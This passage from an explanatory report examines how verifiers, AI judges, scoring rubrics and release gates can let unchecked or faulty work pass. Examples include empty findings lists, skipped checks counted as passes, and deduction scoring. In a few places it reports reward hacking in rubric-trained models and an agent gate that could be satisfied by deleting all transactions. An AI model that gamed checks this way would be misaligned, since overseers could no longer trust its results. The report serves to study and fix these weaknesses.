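If one proof in five is faulty, as in the earlier example, the Putnam100 rates give a risk that a passed proof is faulty of 13.9% with voting, 7.2% with OSVerify and 2.7% with the trained validator. If only one proof in twenty is sound, about two thirds of passed proofs would be faulty even with the trained validator. The validator would still save a lot of work, since an expert would have to read about three passed proofs to find a sound one, compared with about 13 after voting.

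The table somewhat overstates performance because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. When they used a more realistic procedure, choosing the thresholds on 100 other sound solutions, voting rejected none of the 58 faulty Putnam100 proofs. OSVerify without the trained validator rejected 45 of them (78%), along with two of the 50 sound ones. Its advantage over voting therefore does not depend on choosing the thresholds on the test proofs.

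Training the validator brought no improvement on Hard2Verify. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the proposer. Roughly 15% of the faulty proofs passed even when OSVerify was allowed to reject up to 10% of the sound ones. The validator cannot confirm an error that the proposer never listed, so only a better search for errors would catch these faulty proofs.

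OSVerify's use of computing shows the same imbalance. On Hard2Verify it used about 187,000 tokens (units of text) per proof, with 49% going to the validator, 28% to splitting the proof and only 23% to the proposer's search for errors. It runs 16 checks on each proposed error and none on a piece with an empty list. Nie and colleagues mention that extra proposer calls on the whole proof can find more errors, so moving some of the computing to the search might help.

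However, skipping the validator would lead to more false rejections, because a verifier that judges many steps has many chances to raise a false alarm. Mahdavi and colleagues tried a simpler form of splitting, in which GPT-OSS-120B judged every step of a proof and accepted the proof only if all the steps passed. Compared with judging whole proofs, this cut the false-pass rate from about 8% to about 1% but raised false rejections from 21% to 64%.

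Splitting a proof also helps less with finding omissions. If a proof covers only one of two required cases, none of the quarters contains the missing case. OSVerify has an error category for incomplete answers, but only the call that checks the whole proof may use it. Such omissions are a weakness of current verifiers. In one analysis by Kong and colleagues, 25 of the 112 faulty proofs that GPT-5.5 passed had structural errors, meaning an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step.

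Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, with stronger models, on current research. It found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results held after corrections. In a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, it found a mistake that human readers and twelve rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

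### Code review prompts that keep the list short

The proof checkers focus mostly on finding possible errors, while makers of code review tools often worry more about listing too many. OpenAI's guide, quoted earlier, limits findings to actionable issues, and Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with the same priority. At least seven AI agents, including specialists in security, performance and documentation, review each large change. A coordinating model collects their findings and decides whether to approve the change.

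In the security specialist's prompt, the "What to Flag" list includes passwords written into the code and injection vulnerabilities, which let an attacker slip commands into a program. The "What NOT to Flag" list includes theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions and suggestions for extra layers of defence where the main ones are adequate. Cloudflare considers the second list more valuable.

With these exclusions, an empty list may also mean that the reviewer noticed a weakness, judged it unlikely to matter and left it out as instructed. That is sensible if the judgment is right, but the list doesn't record the judgment, so nobody can check it later.

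Cloudflare's system approves a change if every specialist returns "LGTM" ("looks good to me") or only trivial suggestions. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier and OSVerify's validator, the coordinator checks the reported problems. It removes duplicates, speculative findings and false positives, and reads the source code if it is unsure about a finding. Cloudflare describes no corresponding check on a specialist that found nothing.

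Each specialist reads only the changed files relevant to its field and decides which other files to open. A change of at most ten lines normally goes to just one general reviewer and the coordinator, unless it touches security-sensitive files. This is a reasonable way to save money, but an approval after this smaller review is less informative than one after a full review, and the rules give both the same label.

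The system handles some failures well. It stops a reviewer that produces no output for 60 seconds and records an error, and it retries when a model's answer is cut off. If Reviewer C's session crashed at the start, the system would probably not count that as a clean review. But the published approval rules don't cover a review in which one specialist never finished, so it is unclear what happens if the retries also fail.

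In its first month, the system completed 131,246 reviews and produced about 1.2 findings per review. Cloudflare presents this low number as a success at avoiding noise. Developers overrode the system on only 0.6% of changes. Neither figure measures false passes, because reviewers that skipped half the files would also produce few findings, and developers have little reason to override an approval. Measuring false passes would require a count of the faults that the reviewers missed, which the post does not give.

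It also omits the number of files each specialist read. The coordinator cannot see which tools the specialists use, so its decision does not depend on what they opened. Of the review tools discussed so far, Qodex comes closest to a coverage statement, with a footer that indicates when it has cut the diff.

A file count would be useful only if its total were clearly defined. Cloudflare's system removes some files before reviewers see the change, including lock files, which record the exact versions of a program's outside software. If the total left these out, a summary could show every file as read even though no reviewer had seen a switch to an unsafe version.

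## Scores that start at full marks and subtract

Many reviews end in a score instead of a list, and under deduction scoring an empty list means full marks. Suppose requirement $i$ has the weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to full marks, $W$. Let $F$ be the requirements in which the verifier found a fault, and $M$ the requirements that it showed to be met. Deduction scoring gives

$$S_{\text{ded}} = W - \sum_{i \in F} w_i.$$

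Addition scoring starts at zero and adds a weight only when the verifier shows that the requirement is met:

$$S_{\text{add}} = \sum_{i \in M} w_i.$$

The two scores are equal if the verifier settled every requirement. Otherwise they differ by the total weight of the requirements it left open. If its findings are right, the score $S$ that the work deserves lies somewhere between them:

$$S_{\text{add}} \le S \le S_{\text{ded}}.$$

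In the opening example, with 10 points for each of the ten requirements, the three reviewers give these results.

| Reviewer | Requirements examined | Deduction | Addition | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 6 | 100 | 60 | 60 to 100 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 to 100 |

Addition scoring separates the three reviewers, but it treats an unexamined requirement as if it were faulty. A reviewer who examined all ten requirements and found four faults would give 60, the same as B, who found none. Deduction scoring makes the opposite mistake and treats an unexamined requirement as sound. Only the range distinguishes sound, faulty and unexamined requirements.

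A range is most useful when a decision depends on a pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, B's work passes whether or not the four unseen requirements are met, so nobody needs to check them. With a pass mark of 80, the work could pass or fail, and B could settle which by finding two of the four requirements met or three faulty. If every requirement is mandatory, the pass mark is 100 and the addition score is enough by itself.

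Ranges are hard to rank, because work that scores 60 to 100 is neither better nor worse than work that scores 70 to 90. A program sorting a thousand submissions needs a single number for each, and adding points is more cautious than subtracting them. The range also allows only for what the verifier left open, so if A overlooked a fault, A's range is still exactly 100.

### Translation grading

Translation researchers use a deduction scoring method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) presents a version developed at Google, in which professional translators mark each error in a segment of text and label its type and severity. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 0 for a purely subjective objection. The score is the total penalty, so a segment with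 no marked errors gets a perfect 0, and the worst possible score is 25.

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe. After a pilot run, Freitag and colleagues added a "non-translation" category for segments so garbled that nobody can reliably pick out individual errors. It deducts 25 points, as much as five major errors. Without it, an annotator might mark one or two errors in a garbled segment and give it a better score than a clumsy but understandable one.

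This category covers a failure of the translation but not of the annotator. A segment that an annotator skips has no marks, so it scores 0. Freitag and colleagues averaged three annotators' scores, which limits the damage. A segment that deserves 25 would still get 16.7 if one of the three skipped it.

When annotators do read everything, the method works well. For English to German, the three human translations had average penalties of 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, while the best machine translation had 2.02. The official ratings from WMT, the annual machine translation competition that supplied the texts, had ranked one of those human translations last out of ten. But good translations get many empty annotations, and their scores are reliable only if those annotators looked for errors. The best translation averaged 0.75, so at least a quarter of its annotations must have contained nothing worse than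 minor punctuation errors.

*Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a later method in which annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type, then give the translation an overall score. It was 32% faster than MQM, and annotators agreed with each other more. Scores calculated from the marked errors alone were worse than those that used the overall rating. An annotator who marks nothing must still give a score, so an empty list with a middling score shows that something was wrong. The score does not prove that anyone read the text, since an annotator can enter 100 without reading it. WMT adopted the method, and according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators used it on the 2024 entries.

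GEMBA-MQM uses a language model as the annotator. Its prompt lists the error types and severities and includes three worked examples. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, tested it with GPT-4o on 500 Chinese-to-English translations that professionals had found free of errors, and on 500 others damaged by swapping in an unrelated phrase. It recognised none of the error-free translations as such. Kim suspects this was because the prompt did not offer "no error" as an answer. The test may also have contributed by highlighting a passage for the model to classify, which suggests that the passage contains an error.

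Changing the prompt helped only a little. The best of nine variants recognised 15.8% of the error-free translations. Another recognised 12.9% of them, but it also labelled 61.8% of a separate set as error-free when every translation in that set had an error. The "no error" option was of little use because the model could not tell when it applied.

The original prompt's main fault was therefore rejecting good translations, the opposite of an undeserved empty list. But it also gave no answer for 8.1% of the thousand translations. Kim counted these separately, but a program that only added up penalties would have recorded them as perfect. Automatic graders can also lose the protection against gibberish. *HiMATE* (2025), another translation grader based on language models, removed the non-translation category to suit its design.

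### A cybersecurity assessment that starts at 110

The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses deduction scoring to assess how well contractors protect sensitive information. Its *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (DoD, 2020) starts each contractor at 110 points, one for each security requirement in the underlying standard, and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 points for each requirement that the contractor has not implemented. For example, a contractor loses 5 points for failing to restrict access to authorised users and 1 point for failing to prevent the reuse of old account identifiers. The possible deductions add up to 313, so before anyone has examined a contractor's systems, its score could be anywhere from −203 to 110.

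Under the methodology, a contractor must have a security plan that describes its systems and how it meets the requirements. If there is no plan, the assessors give no score and record that they could not complete the assessment. It would be sensible to treat reviewer C's situation the same way.

Reviewer B's situation is less clear. During the COVID-19 pandemic, DoD introduced remote assessments, which leave out the demonstration or testing of some requirements. The methodology states that this gives an incomplete understanding of the risk and allows for a later visit to check the "items not assessed", but it has no rule for scoring them in the meantime. Contractors lose points only for requirements they have not met, so on a literal reading they lose no points for an unassessed requirement. Each of these assessments begins with the contractor's self-assessment, so in practice the contractor's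 answer probably stands.

However, another rule gives the contractor 14 business days after an assessment to show that it meets any requirements "not observed by the assessment team". Contractors would hardly need this chance if assessors always gave full credit for requirements they had not observed.

DoD attaches a confidence level to each score: low for a self-assessment, medium for an official review of the plan, and high for a thorough check of the evidence. The level roughly indicates how much was checked, but remote and on-site checks both count as high. The database that procurement officials consult shows the level and the total, such as 105 out of 110, but not the result for each requirement. A contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also limits the record to this summary. An official who sees 105 therefore cannot tell how many of those points belong to requirements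 that nobody tested.

The newer rule for the department's certification programme closes most of this gap. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, as of June 2026, assessors must mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. "Met" requires evidence in final form, not drafts or working papers. Unlike some other official forms, the rule has no "not observed" option, so an assessor without evidence presumably has to choose "not met".

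Once every requirement needs a finding, subtracting and adding give the same total. The rule describes the score for its highest level both ways, as the maximum minus one point for each requirement not met and as the number of requirements met. Subtraction therefore does harm only when a requirement with no finding gets full credit. A contractor can still get points it shouldn't, because "not applicable" counts the same as "met". For example, a contractor that wrongly claims to have no publicly accessible systems could keep the 5 points for separating such systems from its internal network.

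### Penalty items and blank answers

Rubrics for AI answers often mix rewards with penalties. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has rubrics written by physicians, with items worth between −10 and +10 points. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the calculation, the score for one answer is

$$H = \frac{\sum_k p_k m_k}{\sum_{p_k > 0} p_k},$$

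where $p_k$ is the number of points for item $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that its description fits the answer and 0 otherwise. Ravichandran and colleagues then raise negative results to 0.

Such a score can be too high because the answer avoids every penalty by containing nothing, or because the judge never looks for the fault that a penalty item describes. If a rubric started at full marks and only penalized harmful content, a blank answer would get a perfect score even from a careful judge. HealthBench prevents this by including items that add points. A blank answer meets none of them, so it scores at most 0.

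A blank answer can score less than 0, because some penalties are for omissions. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop. An answer loses 10 points if it doesn't tell the clinician to call for emergency help, so a blank answer would score −10 out of a possible 25. Ravichandran and colleagues' medical assistant, DR. INFO, also left this out but earned 7 points for recommending fluids, for a total of −3. The adjustment raises both scores to 0. *InclusionMed* (2026) applies the limit only to the average over all answers, which keeps such differences. It also counts runs as failures if they time out or remain invalid after retries.

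Some scoring rules reintroduce credit for a blank answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to measure rewards and penalties on one scale, so they gave credit for each penalty avoided. If $P$ is the total of the positive points and $N$ the total size of the penalties, the new score is

$$H' = \frac{PH + N}{P + N}.$$

An answer that earns no points and incurs no penalties scores $H = 0$ under the original HealthBench rule but $H' = N/(P+N)$ under the new one. One set of answers from an untrained model averaged 0.212 under the original rule and 0.474 under the new one. These averages imply that penalties make up about a third of the total weight, so such an answer would score about 0.33 under the new rule.

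Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the change raises scores but does not reorder the models they compared. Two answers to the same question always keep their order, because $P$ and $N$ are the same for both. The extra credit matters more when a gate has a fixed pass mark, since a score of 0.33 would pass if the mark were 0.3. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, remove the extra credit by subtracting the credit for avoided penalties before dividing by $P$, which brings the score back to $H$.

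A rubric item with a positive weight can still reward a blank answer. *RuACT* (2026) tells its judge that the answer "Apples are red" satisfies the item "Does not mention strawberries". A blank answer would satisfy it too. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, every item had a positive weight, but 8.6% of the items asked for the absence of something. Items that require content, such as a specific warning, protect against blank answers, whether the rubric rewards the warning or penalises its absence.

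Another approach is to score omissions and errors differently. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) describes a rubric that divides 100 points equally among the criteria that apply. For most of its dimensions, a criterion earns full credit if met, half if partly met, nothing if omitted, and minus half if answered incorrectly. A blank answer therefore scores 0 out of 100.

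### When the judge never looks for the fault

Positive items help much less when a judge skips the penalty items. The HealthBench grading prompt, reproduced in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), tells the judge to mark a penalty item "false" if the response is good, because the undesirable description does not apply. A judge can also mark it "false" without checking for the fault. The prompt for penalty items in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) allows only a verdict of present or not present and forbids explanations, so a "not present" verdict looks the same whether or not the judge checked.

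Suppose a rubric has positive items worth 100 points and one 40-point penalty for recommending a dangerous dose. The middle two columns are for a judge that checks everything, and the last is for one that grades the positive items correctly but never checks the doses.

| Answer | Penalty item only, starting at 100 | Positive and penalty items | Positive and penalty items, doses unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
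| Blank | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete and safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Complete, with a dangerous dose | 60 | 60 | 100 |

The positive items lower the blank answer's score from 100 to 0, but they don't solve the problem of the unchecked dose. They would reveal the failure of a judge like reviewer C if it answered "false" to everything, because the total would be 0. But a judge like reviewer B, which skips only the penalties, still gives the dangerous answer full marks.

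Penalty items are also harder to check properly. A judge can confirm that an answer recommends fluids by finding one sentence, but it has to read every sentence to confirm that none contains a dangerous dose. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a similar problem in code review, where a rubric required a coding agent to merge repetitive tests into a shared form. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, identified some tests that the agent had merged but missed others that it had left repetitive, and passed the work.

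Omissions are even harder to catch for a judge that only looks for problems, because a missing fact leaves no text to object to. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on notes of medical consultations that they had first corrected against the transcripts. Each flawed note was paired with a version without the flaw, and the judges also had the transcript. They scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

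Fox and colleagues improved detection by turning each possible omission into a positive item. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. Another flagged 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, but the original judges had not flagged such notes reliably more often than perfect ones.

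A judge can also give credit for a positive item without finding the content it requires. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular item and had another model delete everything that justified the credit, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When general remarks were deleted instead, the two models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so removing the required content did lower the rate, but by far too little. Addition scoring is only as good as the judge's evidence that an item is met, so a few vague sentences may earn points that a blank answer would not.

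Adding more positive items also has a drawback. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics that gave 90.2% of their weight to required content. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges without them preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more false claims, which the rubrics seldom penalised.

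Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, respond by also scoring the answer's own sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the grader finds it both necessary and factually correct. This applies addition scoring to faults, since the absence of a complaint is not enough. The final reward combines the share of sentences that earn credit with the share of the rubric that the answer covers. A blank answer gets 0. In a comparison judged by GPT-5.4, a model trained this way beat its untrained version on 68.0% of medical questions, compared with 10.6% for a model trained on rubric coverage alone. The grader must judge every sentence, including the one with the dangerous dose, but it can still judge wrongly.

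## Release checks that count violations

A gate can turn missing results into a pass even when the verifier has correctly recorded that they are missing. Many gates pass the work if they find no violation, and a check that never ran has no violation to report. Here are three common ways of writing such a rule in Python:

```python
findings = []                        # nothing ran, so nothing was found
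len(findings) == 0                   # True

results = []                         # no check produced a result
all(r == "pass" for r in results)    # True

answer = None                        # the check gave no answer
answer != False                      # True
```

The first rule counts violations and gets zero. The second tests whether every result is a pass, which is true of an empty list because it contains no non-passing results. The third tests whether the answer is anything other than "false", and `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, satisfies that test.

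*Bounded Loops* describes a gate for an AI agent that had to repair a set of accounts. The gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could meet both conditions by deleting all the transactions. Its instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for that. Reviewers easily overlook a loophole like this because each condition looks sensible.

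Another gate from the same collection was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reporters (published series of court decisions), so it could find only citations to those reporters. When a document cited an invented case from an unlisted reporter, the gate found no citations, counted no invalid ones and passed the document.

*Bounded Loops* reports 47 gates with this flaw in its own catalogue of agent tasks, all in code that had passed review and shipped. The fix is to check that the items exist before testing them, and the accounts gate now confirms that no original transactions are missing. Setting the minimum takes some judgement, because a gate that requires ten citations would reject a sound document that needs only three.

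### A gate that passed in 48 seconds

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed builds for about two weeks without running all its checks. The gate tested software that searched stored sensor readings for specified conditions. Two of the gate's checks tested for false alarms, and eight tested whether the software's results were consistent.

In the run Jeon documents, the gate passed the build after 48 seconds, even though only six of the eight consistency checks and neither of the two false-alarm checks had run. The only visible sign of trouble was the short running time, which looked like good performance.

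Five parts of the system contributed to the result.

1. The test environment waited for one database to be ready but not for another, so the checks could query the second before it contained anything.
2. The step that loads the test data caught the resulting error, issued a warning and continued.
3. Each check that needed the missing data recorded an empty result and the status "unavailable".
4. The gate collected the checks that had produced a result and counted the failures among them. For false alarms, it found zero failures in zero results.
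5. The consistency rule combined the available results and tested only whether the answer was "false", so a missing answer would also have passed.

Each part is reasonable on its own, and the "unavailable" status was accurate. The gate lost that information when it dropped the unavailable checks before applying its rules. It never compared the number of results with the number of checks that should have run. With six consistency results available, leaving out the other two would have been enough for a pass.

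The repaired gate works out the expected number of checks from their definitions, so the number rises automatically when someone adds a check. It also has a third outcome, "unable to determine", which blocks the build. In code, the repaired conditions amount to this:

```python
len(results) == expected and all(r == "pass" for r in results)
answer is True
```

The gate failed on its next run because still only six of the eight consistency checks had run. It passed again only when all eight ran. Six of the eleven regression tests for the new decision rule failed on the old code, which had treated a run with no results as a pass. Jeon recommends always including a test input in which every check fails to run, because an input in which every check succeeds passes under both rules and can't reveal the flaw.

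The repair works only if the expected number comes from an independent source. If `expected` is also zero, the first condition passes again. Jeon later made a similar mistake in a tool that searched files for confidential terms before they entered a code repository. The tool excluded renamed files before counting, so a renamed file with a forbidden term added passed with zero files examined, despite a guard Jeon had added against empty checks.

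The count also does not measure how well a check detects faults. Jeon's repaired gate prints whether each detector found what it should, but this does not affect the verdict. One detector was above its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped detecting anything, the gate would still have passed the build. The repair addresses coverage, $c$, but not the detection rate, $d$.

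Jeon, the sole author, does not identify the system, so outsiders cannot inspect the gate. Readers have only Jeon's account of the duration and the counts, although anyone can confirm the logical error by running the code. Jeon shows the flaw only in the two rules that decided this run. The paper adds eight related cases, but they cannot show how common this kind of error is, because Jeon was looking for it and did not record how many of the systems Jeon checked did not have it.

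### Errors that count as passes

Some gates are designed to pass when an input is missing. Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, offers an LLM judge that returns 1 if an agent's output meets every required criterion and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps working until it scores 1 or runs out of steps. According to Mastra's documentation page *Rubric scorer*, the judge also returns 1 if it finds no rubric. This lets developers use one setup for tasks with and without a rubric. But if a developer supplies the rubric under the wrong name, the agent would presumably stop after its first attempt, with the same score as if it had met every criterion.

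An LLM judge may also give credit to a run that never finished. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used a second model to audit suspicious positive scores from its judge. The audit found 143 scores without adequate support, including some for runs that had timed out and others for agents stuck in a loop. The benchmark reset these scores to zero. Fixed rules selected the scores for audit, so the audit may have missed other unsupported scores.

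The program that reads a judge's answer can also introduce errors. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge labelled answers to trivia questions with words such as CORRECT and INCORRECT. The program searched for "CORRECT" first, and because "INCORRECT" contains that word, it counted every INCORRECT label as correct. The first run showed 190 correct answers, none incorrect and ten retracted. The researchers noticed the error because they had already read some wrong answers, and because such a small model could not plausibly have got everything right. A long run with no failures is therefore a reason to check the gate's code as well as the judge.

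Checking the output's format catches only some failures. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that LLM judges sometimes produced malformed JSON and sometimes valid JSON with no useful content. A format check rejects only the malformed JSON. An empty findings list is also valid JSON, and it is the correct output when the work is sound.

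Other evaluations keep the judge's failures separate from its verdicts. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, requires the judge to follow a fixed format. If the output does not conform, the benchmark retries, and if the output still cannot be read, it reports an evaluation failure, so that readers do not mistake the judge's failure for a poor answer.

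*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes a stricter approach, labeling an unreadable judgment "unknown" and scoring it zero. This prevents undeserved passes but lowers the tested model's score when the judge is at fault. When output is malformed, the pipeline in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) records the error and moves on to the next item without retrying. These failures can be traced, but the final results can still mislead if they cover only the items that produced a score.

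*Bounded Loops* reports an early test of its gates on deliberately damaged work in which 84 of 233 cases ended as "not judged" and dropped out of the error rate. The gates gave no verdict on any case for seven tasks, yet the error rate for the remaining cases looked perfect.

A check correctly recorded as skipped can also be counted as a pass later. Projects on GitHub can require certain checks before anyone merges a change. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists "success", "skipped" and "neutral" as successful results. If a job fails, GitHub skips any job that depends on it. A project that requires only the dependent job may therefore allow the merge because the earlier job failed.

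The Anthropic review service described earlier ends every completed run as "neutral", so making it a required check would not block a change it had failed to review. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which proposes a gate for records of what AI agents did, therefore makes its check report a failure, never "skipped" or "neutral", if the evidence is missing.

CircleCI, a company that runs automated checks, announced in *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* in 2025 that it would follow GitHub's approach and count skipped jobs as successful, including those that an earlier failure had prevented from running. It postponed the change after feedback from users. In *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it announced that it would instead send GitHub no result for skipped jobs, so that required checks must run and pass.

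### Vacuity in formal verification and a signature checker

Researchers in formal verification found a version of this problem in the 1990s. The earlier example, a rule that every request must eventually receive an answer, can be written as

$$\forall t\,\bigl(\text{request}(t) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' \ge t:\ \text{answer}(t')\bigr).$$

A program can check whether such a rule holds only because no request ever occurs. It replaces part of the formula and checks the formula again. If the rule still holds after "answer" is replaced with "false", the answers did not affect the result. A formula holds vacuously if it holds and contains a part that can be replaced with anything without changing the result.

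Beer and colleagues formalised the idea in a 1997 conference paper and a 2001 journal article. From their experience with hardware at IBM, they reported that about 20% of formulas were typically found to be trivially valid in the first verification runs. In a passage that Hill quotes, they said this "always points to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. However, Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users consider some of these results meaningless. A vacuous pass is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the work is faulty. The 20% figure comes from hardware formulas and offers little guidance on how often AI reviewers return vacuous passes.

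The replacement method would not have worked directly on Jeon's gate. It requires a claim written separately from the procedure that checks it, and a model to check the altered claim on. The gate's claim existed only in its code, and the gate had already discarded the missing checks by the time it applied its rules.

Security software has had the same kind of flaw. The tool cosign verifies signed statements, called attestations, about packaged software. According to *CVE-2022-35929 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions before 1.10.1 could pass a package that had no attestation of the requested type, as long as it had a validly signed one of another type. For example, a check for an attestation in SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, succeeded on a package that had an attestation about vulnerabilities but none in SPDX. A gate that relied on cosign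 could therefore have approved software without the component list it was supposed to require.

### Whether to stop when results are missing

A gate fails open if it lets work through when something goes wrong, and fails closed if it stops the work. Failing closed can block sound work for no good reason. GitHub gives the example of a required build that runs only when a file in a certain folder changes. If a change affects only other files, the build never starts and the change waits indefinitely for its result. GitHub advises against requiring workflows that can be skipped this way. Jeon's repaired gate is strict only in the automated build system, so developers can still work offline on their own machines.

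Stopping a run can also prevent an easy repair. In *Bounded Loops*, 24 checkers treated an agent's empty or malformed output as a breakdown of the checker, so the run ended, although the agent could have fixed the output if it had received the error message. The remedy was to base the response on who was responsible for the file. If the agent should have produced it, the gate rejects the work and the agent tries again, but if the file is the gate's own reference data, the run stops because the agent cannot repair it.

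A simple comparison of costs helps with the choice. Let $q$ be the probability that work with a missing result is faulty, $L$ the cost of releasing a fault, and $B$ the cost of holding the work until someone resolves the problem. Holding it is worthwhile if

$$qL > B.$$

If checks go missing for reasons unrelated to the work, $q$ is the ordinary fault rate, $p$. At $p = 0.2$, holding the work is worthwhile if it does less than a fifth as much harm as releasing a fault. An automatic retry can make $B$ very small. The case for stopping is also stronger when the problem is lasting. In Jeon's example, the gate let every build through for two weeks, repeating the risk each time, whereas stopping once would have exposed the missing database.

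The argument is stronger if faulty work prevents checks from running. In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) studied an AI agent that builds interactive software on request. Automated checks opened each build in a browser and tested it. If a build looked unsafe to test, the system skipped most of these checks and recorded them as passes. Over four runs, it skipped them on 144 of 895 broken builds but on only one of 972 acceptable ones. The affected checks could therefore catch at most about 84% of the broken builds, even if they worked perfectly whenever they ran.

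We can apply these skip rates to the earlier example, in which 20% of the work is faulty and a check, when it runs, detects 80% of faults and raises false alarms on 10% of sound work.

| Treatment of a skipped check | Risk after a pass | Sound work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a pass | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Counts as a failure | 4.5% | 10.1% |

Failing closed would nearly halve the risk and stop almost no additional sound builds. The 4.5% is below the 5.3% calculated earlier for complete coverage because a skipped check here is a strong sign of a fault. At $p = 0.2$, about 97% of the builds with skipped checks would be broken. Even if only 1% of all builds were faulty, that share would be about 61%, although this estimate depends heavily on the single acceptable build with skipped checks.

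Xu's results come from one system over a short period, and the four runs may share some builds. The labels "broken" and "acceptable" also depend partly on the system's own AI judge. Failing closed may help less than it appears to in the table. In one run, the system skipped checks on 39 broken builds and one acceptable build. A separate check for script errors, which ran on every build, also found uncaught errors in 39 broken builds and one acceptable build. If these were the same builds, a gate that already blocked builds with uncaught errors would gain little by also blocking those with skipped checks.

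A release check that stops when results are missing does not help if a judge completes its review but leaves the list of issues empty by mistake. The AI judge in Xu's system recorded both a verdict and a list of issues for each build, and the list was empty in 32.5% of its rejections. A check that only counted issues would have passed those builds, and a count of completed reviews would not have revealed the error.

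## Asking for an answer on every item

A findings list records only the items where a reviewer found a problem, so its reader has to guess whether the rest were checked. The simplest fix is to require a yes or no on every item. If reviewer B from the opening example must give ten verdicts and gives only six, a program can count the four that are missing. Under the US defence department's certification rule, described earlier, human assessors must already give a finding on each requirement.

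Survey researchers have compared these two formats for decades, asking people either to tick everything on a list that applies or to answer yes or no for each item. Their respondents answer questions about themselves and don't review anyone's work, but these studies are still the best experiments on the effect of changing the format.

### Tick lists and forced answers

The survey researchers Sudman and Bradburn pointed out in 1982 that an unticked box can mean that the entry does not apply, that the person is undecided, or that the person overlooked it. If every entry requires a yes or no, an overlooked entry shows up as missing, but an undecided person still has to choose one.

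Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, ran 16 comparisons of the two formats in surveys of students at one American university. The questions asked, for example, which campus services the students used and which sports teams they followed. Students marked an average of 4.1 entries per question on check-all lists and said yes to 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no for every entry. They also spent about two and a half times as long on the forced-choice version. Clicking "no" accounts for some of the extra time, but probably not all of it.

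The lists averaged 12.5 entries, so a typical tick list came back with about 8.4 blank boxes. If the forced answers are right, 0.9 of those, or roughly one in nine, should have been ticked.

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran a larger randomised experiment in 2018 with 4,581 American adults. Half of them ticked bad experiences on two lists of six, and half answered yes or no to each one. The yes-or-no group was more likely to report each of the twelve experiences, by 8 percentage points on average.

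The size of the gap shows how much a blank box is worth. Let $t$ be the share of people to whom an item applies and $k$ the share who tick it. If nobody ticks a box wrongly, then

$$P(\text{applies} \mid \text{not ticked}) = \frac{t-k}{1-k}.$$

The table takes the forced answers as the true rate, $t$.

| Experience | Tick list | Forced answer | Unticked boxes that should have been ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
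| Overcharged by a mechanic or home repairer | 36% | 52% | 25% |
| Lost a job and struggled to find another (self or family) | 51% | 63% | 24% |
| Filed for bankruptcy (self or family) | 27% | 37% | 14% |
| Refused coverage by a health insurer | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Treated for addiction (self or family) | 28% | 32% | 6% |

Pew's tick lists included a "none of these" box, so people with nothing to report could say so, but the lists still produced fewer reports than asking about each item separately. This suggests that having a reviewer write "no issues found" when the list is empty would not be as effective as requiring an answer on every item, because one general denial takes no more thought than leaving every box blank.

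### More thought, or a habit of saying yes

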